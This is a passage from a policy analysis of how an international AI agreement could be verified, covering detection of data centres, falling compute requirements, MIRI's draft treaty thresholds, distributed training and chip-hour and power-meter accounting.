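This is accurate enough to identify a large site but not to audit one. Suppose an operator declares 60,000 H100s, which would draw 72 MW, and the verifier estimates 100 MW from the cooling equipment. That difference, a factor of 1.4, could easily be an error in the model, or it could be another 23,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months. To tell which, the verifier would need better evidence from inside the site, such as power meter readings, and so would need the operator's consent.

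### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what outsiders can learn about a site when the country doesn't give them access. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI investigation that used commercial satellite images and public documents.

Huawei's campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. The images show few cooling towers in the north zone, so the researchers concluded that its buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. The west and south zones had four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power.

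The researchers also looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades move because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different time. On this evidence, three of the four buildings were running by August 2026.

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger area, which gives 170 MW for the three working buildings. For the fourth, it relies partly on a local government notice that Huawei had filed completion papers around 23 September.

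The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so the total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

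The top of the range is nearly four times the bottom, but even at the bottom, Horinger is large enough to belong in any register of large clusters. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. The same computation would take 80 days with 36,000 and about 20 with 141,000.

The estimate is much less useful for counting a country's chips. According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from satellite images, and the Horinger case supports their argument. The chip count for Horinger depends on sales figures, so a verifier who doubted those figures could not use it to check them. The images of Horinger would look the same if Huawei had made 100,000 more chips than anyone thought.

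### Sites that nobody has mapped

Horinger was publicly known, since Huawei publishes documents about it and construction began with an official ceremony. A site that nobody has mentioned is harder to find.

Epoch AI usually starts with company announcements, news or existing databases, then turns to satellite images. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, the researchers searched one county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres.

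Searching a county for data centres is feasible, but searching a continent is much harder. FAS considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look generic. Automated search software would need many labelled images to learn from, and FAS regards it as mostly an idea so far. Clouds block the view in some regions, and a recent, sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

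Epoch AI's *Data centers* database lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, an average of about 160 megawatts each. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. So a serious effort has left around half of the world's AI compute unmapped, even though most of its owners presumably weren't hiding it.

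That is a warning, but 46% is not the limit of the method. Epoch AI, a non-profit, uses mostly public sources and deliberately concentrates on big sites that opened in 2024 or later, while a government has its own satellites and can demand records from electricity companies. Epoch AI names data centres below 100 MW as a weakness, because many of them together could hold a significant amount of compute.

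### Making owners and utilities report

Governments want to know how much electricity data centres use so that they can plan power stations and grids. The records they collect for this purpose could also help a verifier of an AI agreement find smaller sites.

The United States has had surprisingly little direct information about how much electricity its data centres use. For the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had to calculate it from equipment shipments and models of how much power each device uses. The report estimates that data centres could account for 11.8% of the country's electricity by 2030.

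On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey to replace such estimates with figures from each site. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover data centres of 1 MW or more and have about 1,400 respondents. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The survey would start in 2027 and also cover groups of buildings that share power and cooling, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (蕃新聞, 2026).

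An owner who is hiding a data centre won't report it. Utilities are a better source because they meter their customers in order to bill them. 蕃新聞 reports two measures that would draw on utilities' records. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Congress passed on 1 December, requires the Energy Information Administration to add computing sites to a form that electricity companies already fill in. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a requirement for utilities in the territory of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads.

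The European Union started earlier and set a lower threshold. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use every year to a European database. The public sees only aggregated figures, and the directive exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection. A regulator could use the database to look for data centres missing from a compute register, but a government's own secret laboratory would probably be exempt.

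None of these rules requires owners to say how many AI chips they have. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity in 2024 went to computing other than AI. A verifier would have to combine the energy records with images or chip sales to pick out the sites worth visiting.

### The size at which a site stops standing out

The smallest data centre that can be detected depends on the kind of evidence used. The table's figures are based on 1.2 kilowatts of site power per H100 and an assumed utilisation of 40%.

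| Site power | Evidence likely to single it out | H100s | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | Satellite images, news and permits | 83,000 | 3.5 days | 35 days |
| 50 MW | The American register of large loads | 42,000 | 7 days | 10 weeks |
| 10 MW | Local grid and permit records | 8,300 | 5 weeks | About a year |
| 1 MW | The proposed EIA survey, if the owner responds | 830 | About a year | Nearly 10 years |

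FAS limits its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may occupy only part of an ordinary commercial building. Sites of 10 MW are common. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 MW, and there are surely more now. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw 6 MW, which they consider too little to be useful for detecting a secret site. The difficulty of detecting small sites matters most if an operator can spread one training run over many of them.

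As chips improve, a given training run also needs a smaller building. Scher and Thiergart cite a yearly improvement of about 1.6 times in computing per watt. That is about tenfold over five years, so a run that needs a 100 MW site today would need a 10 MW site by then.

Existing sites already differ widely in how much power they use per unit of computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google has 199,000 H100-equivalents there on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Dividing a site's power by its computing capacity shows how much a cluster of 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, would draw at that site's efficiency.

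| Site | Power per H100-equivalent | Power for 29,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 2026 | 2.1 kW | 61 MW |
| Google Omaha, 2026 | 1.2 kW | 35 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | 0.44 kW | 13 MW |

The cluster would be big enough for FAS's method if it used Huawei's chips, but little more than one of the 500 if it used the chips Google is expected to have in 2028. As a side effect, American export controls have made China's clusters easier to spot from above, because less efficient chips need bigger buildings and more cooling.

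Efficiency gains do not make old chips easier to hide. At the H100's efficiency, the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have taken into China would draw nearly 800 MW if they all ran at once, more than four times as much as Horinger's computers. They are probably spread over many sites, but each site needs a good power supply. Watching buildings is therefore most useful for finding the older chips that a new register would miss.

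### Data centres under water

Some researchers have worried that a state might hide a data centre on the seabed, where cameras can't see it and the water would cool it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether anyone could train a leading model this way, using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s.

They found power and cooling manageable. Submarine cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW that such a cluster would need. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians on land can replace a part or clean a connector within hours, whereas today's underwater capsules stay sealed until a ship lifts them out. A wealthy state could instead install a lot of spare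 equipment, but that would take a lot of money and time.

Existing underwater data centers are also tiny by comparison. Microsoft's capsule off Orkney, which ran from 2018 to 2020, held 864 servers and drew 240 kilowatts. A partly submerged Chinese facility off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

A large underwater cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. Teague and colleagues expect that in most coastal waters its heat would be indistinguishable from natural variations in sea temperature. Underwater microphones would work slightly better, but they would have to be fairly close, and the cluster would sound like other electrical equipment at sea.

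Building a data centre on the seabed would be much easier to notice than running one. Only a few countries have shipyards that can make large pressure vessels. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and fewer lay the heavy power cables that a cluster would need. Satellites can monitor the yards and track the ships. Repairs would also bring ships back to the same spot. Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is an unlikely place for a secret data centre, and that a state would find it easier to hide one on land. They still recommend that intelligence agencies keep watch, because monitoring that began after the cables were laid would miss the most revealing stage.

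A verifier who starts late can partly make up for it with old satellite images. Satellite companies and space agencies keep these, and FAS notes that they are easier to obtain than new ones. If a building attracts suspicion in 2027, analysts can look at images taken before it had a roof and sometimes see from the foundations how many rows of computer racks the builders planned.

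## The sceptics' case that dangerous models need less compute each year

Inspectors, auditors and satellite analysts all find large clusters more easily than small ones. Sceptics of compute rules doubt that this will help for long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If a law bans dangerous training above a fixed compute threshold, more of that training will fall below the threshold each year, and verifiers will have to look for smaller and smaller clusters to catch it.

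In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that lawmakers never explained why they chose those numbers, and that the relationship between compute and risk is changing too quickly for any fixed number to stay right. Small models keep improving because developers now clean their training data more carefully and use better training methods. A finished model can also give better answers if it uses more compute while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

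Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than it looks. She points out that Aya 23 8B, released in 2024, easily outperforms the older BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many weights. But a model with 4.5% of the weights uses as much compute if it trains on 22 times as much text. The comparison shows that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability, but it is weaker evidence that capable models need less compute.

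Fixed thresholds can also end up covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Both problems can occur together, because more models cross the threshold as leading developers spend more, while the models below it also become more capable. Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, combined with several measures of performance. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but it would work poorly for a ban on agents, for the same reason as the rising threshold that the Joint Research Centre study recommends.

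*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but argues that it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. It adds that requiring registration has little downside. This is a good defence of a registry, because a badly chosen threshold for registration mostly causes unnecessary paperwork or a few missing entries. A ban needs a more accurate threshold, because the penalty for crossing it is much greater and a dangerous model below it is legal.

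### How fast the requirement falls

The sceptics' argument comes down to one formula:

compute needed after t years = starting compute ÷ g^t

The factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year is g. If g is 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 3.3×10^25 next year and 1.1×10^25 the year after. The table shows how long the compute needed takes to fall to each lower power of ten, and how large a cluster the developer would need to finish the run in 100 days.

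| Compute needed | H100s for 100 days | Site power | Years from now if g = 1.5 | If g = 3 | If g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 35 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3.5 MW | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.35 MW | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 0.035 MW | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3 |

If the compute needed for the same capability fell threefold each year (g = 3), the site's power demand would drop below 1 MW, the cut-off in the proposed American energy survey, after a little over three years. If computing per watt also kept improving by 1.6 times a year, the drop would take about two years and three months.

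The usual value of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 based on the prices of open models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a slower rate for image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

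More recent estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each level of capability, it measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach that level fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with weights chosen by judgement was about 60-fold.

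MIRI calls this catch-up progress, because it measures how little compute developers need to match a level that someone else has already reached. That measure is relevant to a ban on models above a known level of danger, but it may exaggerate what a secret project could do. Developers can tune a model to the benchmarks used to score it, and they can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. Distillation requires access to a stronger model, so if a treaty stopped developers from making models stronger than those that already exist, a cheat could use it to match existing models but would probably struggle to get far beyond them.

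Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, found published estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 1.1 and 300 each year. The article's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho concedes that the 2024 study wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and that correcting this could change its result a lot.

| Estimate | Training included | g | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
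|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Pre-training | About 3 | 4.2 |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | All | 16 to 60 | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All | 10 (2 to 50) | 2 (1.2 to 6.6) |

This uncertainty matters for a regulator who lowers the threshold on a schedule. A regulator who assumed that g was 3 would cut a threshold of 10^26 to 1.1×10^25 after two years. If g was really 10, the threshold should have been cut to 10^24, so the regulator's figure would be 11 times too high. The regulator could correct the schedule by testing new models, but only after someone had trained them.

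### Turning a predictor into an agent

The calculation so far applies to a developer that trains its model from scratch. A developer that already had an exempt predictor would have to hide only the later agent training.

Further training of a pre-trained model may need far less compute than pre-training, because it builds on what the model has already learned. The model mainly has to learn which of its possible responses lead to success. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 10^24 FLOP, which would take 290 H100s running for 100 days, compared with 29,000 for pre-training over the same period.

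If both kinds of training become more efficient at the same rate, the one that uses less compute will fall below any given threshold first. If efficiency triples each year and one kind uses a hundredth as much compute as the other, it will fall below the threshold 4.2 years earlier. A threshold that works well for pre-training could therefore already be too high for agent training.

The figure of 1% is a weak basis for policy, though. Fine-tuning includes modest changes, such as teaching a model a new style, but training a highly capable agent by reinforcement learning can take much more compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which its developer made from V3 mainly by reinforcement learning, at about 4×10^24. The difference is about a third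 of V3's training compute. Both figures are rounded, so the true share could be much smaller or larger, but it is probably well above 1%.

Epoch AI says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. A regime with an exemption would badly need such data, because the exemption makes the verifier's search only three times harder if agent training takes a third of the compute used in pre-training, but a hundred times harder if it takes 1%.

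A developer can also improve a model without further training by letting it use more compute when it answers. Ord (2025) warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one above it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. At a g of 3, that equals about two years of progress. But the gains eventually level off. Ord doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times more compute when answering. Using a lot of compute to answer also requires many chips, so the verifier may still have a large cluster to find.

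### Whether the largest developers stay ahead

One reply to the sceptics is that better methods help everyone, including the developers with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more people can afford to train a model of a given capability, from a performance effect, where developers can train more capable models with the compute they already have. A developer with 100 times as much compute as a rival can usually apply the same new methods and so stay ahead.

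If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a company with 100 times as much compute as smaller groups has a lead of 4.2 years over them. Governments would normally see a dangerous capability first in a large, known company, and would have that long to prepare before smaller groups could reproduce it. If the factor is 10, they would have two years.

This is a good argument for concentrating on the leaders when the law allows them to keep going. It is weaker under a general ban, because developers who obeyed would stop at the threshold, while anyone training in secret would keep benefiting from better methods and could eventually overtake them. An exemption for predictors might preserve part of the lead, because lawful developers could keep training large predictors and use them to defend against hidden agents. That depends on whether a predictor can contain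 an agent of similar ability, which nobody has yet shown.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues question whether small projects have gained as much from better methods as the usual estimates imply. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total improvement of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. To see where it came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to perform equally well.

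Individually, most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, and including other researchers' estimates for improvements outside these tests raised the total to about 76 times. That left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

They then compared the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3×10^16. To illustrate how large such a difference could become, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25.

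When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, or about 2.1 times a year. At that rate, the compute needed would take 6.2 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP.

The argument extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which Epoch AI notes stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and at less than 10^17 for the older design. The experiments also left out better data, reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their records of past models and judged it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, but someone needs to repeat them at a larger scale.

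Even if the result is correct, it offers little reassurance about secret clusters. The gains were small at a scale of 10^16 FLOP, which 16 H100s perform in less than two seconds. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be well above the scale at which the estimated improvement is more than 3,000-fold, so it would benefit from most of the known advances.

Their result is more encouraging about future advances. A method that works only at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers limited to small runs could overlook it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might substantially slow the discovery of better methods. If so, a ban on large runs would reduce both g and the size of runs.

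### Slowing the research

MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict research directly, by banning work that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and protecting informants. MIRI considers this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In any training run large enough to need permission, developers could use only techniques from an approved list.

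If these measures cut g from 3 to 1.5, the compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP run would take 11.4 years to fall to 10^24 FLOP, instead of 4.2. But there is no evidence yet of how much the measures would reduce g. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. MIRI cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

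In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who helped write MIRI's treaty, describes several ways research limits could fail. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may refuse to let foreigners inspect classified programmes. Barnett also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make people forget a published method, although they can collect chips after a treaty takes effect.

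The most serious problem may be AI systems that do the research themselves. Between August and October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

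If algorithmic efficiency improved twice as fast, two years of progress would fit into one, so a g of 3 would become 9. The compute needed would then fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. With a speed-up of 1.4, the same fall would take three years.

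METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured how quickly one company's models improved, not how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability was falling. Outsiders also can't fully check its conclusion because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which might have helped other developers. If Anthropic can keep its methods secret, a hidden project elsewhere won't benefit from them immediately.

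Better methods may also achieve only so much without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which improved algorithms increase capabilities only if developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, a cap on compute would prevent much of the gain from automated research. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. That observation comes from a company whose access to compute is still growing, so it doesn't show what would happen under a cap.

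METR's finding undermines one assumption in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft allows people to keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models didn't obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. If current models can, a ban on human research would still let models do some of the most productive research. Barnett says a treaty would then have to require monitoring of how people use finished models, which is much harder than monitoring training.

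### MIRI's limits

MIRI's draft treaty sets very low thresholds because compute requirements are falling. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts all further training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. Developers would need permission for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility.

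*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, four of which specify thresholds. MIRI's sets its limit on training at 10^24 FLOP. Of the other three, one would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two would ban it above 10^27. One of those two would regulate clusters at least as fast as about 100 H100s, and the other would regulate clusters at least as fast as about 1,000.

MIRI chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP because it expected models trained below that level with 2025 methods to be safe, with some room for progress. That room is limited, because DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the leading models in August 2025, took only three times as much compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 within the limit after one year, or in less than six months if g is 10.

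The limit on clusters is meant to make illegal runs too slow to be worthwhile. For 16 H100s at 40% utilisation:

time to reach the limit = 10^24 ÷ (16 × 4×10^14) ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

MIRI calculates two years because it assumes 50% utilisation and a shorter number format that the chips process twice as fast. The table shows the results of both sets of assumptions for all three thresholds.

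| Threshold | Rule above it | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation | On MIRI's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Permission and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training | Ban | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | 5 years | 2 years |

The middle row shows that someone with an unregistered cluster could exceed the post-training limit within six months, and perhaps in ten weeks. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and had published the weights of many of them. These open-weight models are obvious starting points for agent training. To make an illegal post-training run take five years as well, the treaty would have to require registration of any cluster with more than one H100.

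The gap would matter even more if governments combined MIRI's limits with an exemption for predictors. MIRI's ban on large pre-training runs at least stops developers from creating new and better starting points. An exemption would allow a steady supply of them, and governments would have to rely mostly on the post-training limit.

The protection also weakens with time. If g is 3, a model that takes five years to train on 16 H100s today will take less than seven months in two years' time and about two months in three years' time. MIRI's low thresholds therefore depend on its research ban.

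### Spreading a run over many small sites

A developer can spread one training run over many small sites, at considerable extra cost in equipment and staff. The draft treaty already forbids this, because it treats chips working on the same job as one cluster wherever they are. But inspectors who find one small site might not be able to connect it to the others.

In April 2026, MIRI amended its definition of a cluster to make such a run harder. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition limited only a site's computing speed and the connections between its machines. The new one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. During training, the chips have to hold the model's weights and several times as much working data, so a memory limit restricts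 what each unregistered site can contribute, even if its chips are slow enough to stay under the limit on computing speed.

MIRI estimates that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model in this way and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. The estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has attempted. MIRI had not yet published the full study when it announced the amendment.

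Doubling the cost would probably not stop a determined government, and at a g of 3, better methods would cancel out the increase in under eight months. The number of sites is a greater obstacle. MIRI estimates that the operation would need tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain the equipment, and any of them could report it. But if better methods reduced the number of sites in proportion to the compute, they would cancel out a fivefold increase in sites in about a year and a half.

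Barnett suggests that if the memory limit is not enough, governments could lower the maximum size of an unregistered cluster or ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers. Both measures would affect many more innocent people.

### Who else the limits would catch

Few private individuals would have to register under MIRI's rules. MIRI set the limit at sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, partly to leave hobbyists alone. But three standard eight-H100 servers in the same building would exceed it, as would every supercomputer. Many universities, hospitals and medium-sized companies would have to register, along with military and intelligence agencies that use powerful chips for other purposes. MIRI expects those agencies to resist and would allow inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, though it acknowledges that this might weaken the treaty.

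The threshold for permission would affect even more people. The Joint Research Centre study cites a cost of $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so a run of 10^22 would cost about $7,000, which many university projects could afford. Before starting one, researchers would have to hand over all their training code, give officials supervised access to the data, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

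The treaty's governing body could grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. These exceptions depend on what a system is for, so a self-driving car could qualify even though it is an agent. A general-purpose predictor would qualify only if the governing body decided it was safe.

Despite all this inconvenience, such low thresholds would provide less certainty than they appear to. MIRI thinks that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 19 kilowatts, roughly as much as 18 American homes. Honest owners would register clusters of that size, but outsiders would have little chance of finding any that went unregistered.

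If methods kept improving, even a limit of 16 would eventually be too high. A single H100 performs about 1.3×10^22 FLOP in a year. About eight years from now with g at 3, or four with g at 10, that would be enough to train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today. Barnett says compute rules would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

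## Can a verifier tell what a declared data centre is running?

Outsiders may never find the smallest hidden clusters, but a developer with a large declared data centre has less need for one. The declared site already has chips, power and a lawful reason to run day and night, so the developer could do undeclared training there. The verifier knows where to look and can ask to install instruments, which must show how much computing the chips did and what kind of work it was.

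### Accounting for chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Baker and colleagues propose measuring all the chip-hours at a site, subtracting those that verified work explains, and examining the remainder. This is the nuclear balance equation with hours in place of kilograms:

unaccounted chip-hours = chips × hours running − chip-hours explained by verified work

Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month, or 720 hours. The total is 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work explains 7.0 million, 0.2 million are left over. At 40% utilisation, they could supply:

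200,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 2.9×10^23 FLOP

That is nearly three times the 10^23 FLOP limit that MIRI's draft treaty sets on further training of existing models, although the gap is only 2.8% of the month's chip-hours. If the same gap appeared every month, it would add up to 3.5×10^24 FLOP in a year, so the verifier should keep a running total of the gaps.

The explanation may well be innocent. Jobs crash, chips sit idle while switched on, and researchers run small experiments without recording them. The operator could produce its logs, but the verifier would have to decide whether to trust them.

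Measuring the total is the easier half of the job. Electricity meters on the units that feed each server can show when its chips are active, and Baker and colleagues would add cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect the meters. To work out how much of the total the declared work explains, the verifier first has to confirm that the work took place. Trusted computers could re-run random pieces of it and check that they get roughly the same results. The verifier then has to calculate how long the work should have taken:

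chip-hours explained = operations in the declared work ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the weak point, because a small error in it has a large effect. Suppose the verifier assumes 40% but the operator achieves 42%. Work that the verifier estimates took 7.0 million chip-hours then took only 6.67 million. This leaves the operator with about 330,000 unaccounted-for chip-hours, enough for another 5×10^23 FLOP.

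Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier assume the operator is very efficient. This protects against cheating but makes less efficient operators look guilty. If the verifier assumes 45% and an honest site achieves 40% all month, the accounts will show 0.8 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours as missing. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, which would also lower their electricity bills. A rival government might not want its own engineers to provide that help.

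The accuracy the verifier needs depends on the size of the site and the limit being enforced. The table shows the share of a month's chip-hours needed to reach each limit, again at 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Chip-hours in a month | Share needed for 10^23 FLOP | Share needed for 10^24 FLOP | Share needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.72 million | 9.6% | 96% | More than the whole month |
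| 10,000 | 7.2 million | 1% | 9.6% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 72 million | 0.1% | 1% | 9.6% |

Accounts accurate to within 5% would be good enough to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP at all three sites, but a limit of 10^23 FLOP only at the smallest. Baker and colleagues accept that instruments outside the chips suit rules under which leaving a small fraction of compute undeclared does no great harm. They suit an exemption for predictors badly, because turning a predictor into an agent may take only a small fraction of the compute used to train the predictor.

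### Why an electricity meter cannot settle the accounts

The verifier could try measuring electricity use instead of guessing at utilisation. Every operation uses some energy, so the energy a site consumes ought to limit how many operations it can have performed. Another advantage is that the verifier can own and seal the meter on the power supply.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how tight that limit is. They measured an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, and found that it used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one common format, energy use varied by a factor of two, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computing.

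They expressed the uncertainty as the largest amount of hidden work that a meter might fail to rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity over the same period. They demonstrated at least 41% on real hardware, and their formula gave an upper limit of 116%. The limit can exceed 100% because they calculated capacity for the declared number format, and the chip handles some other formats faster.

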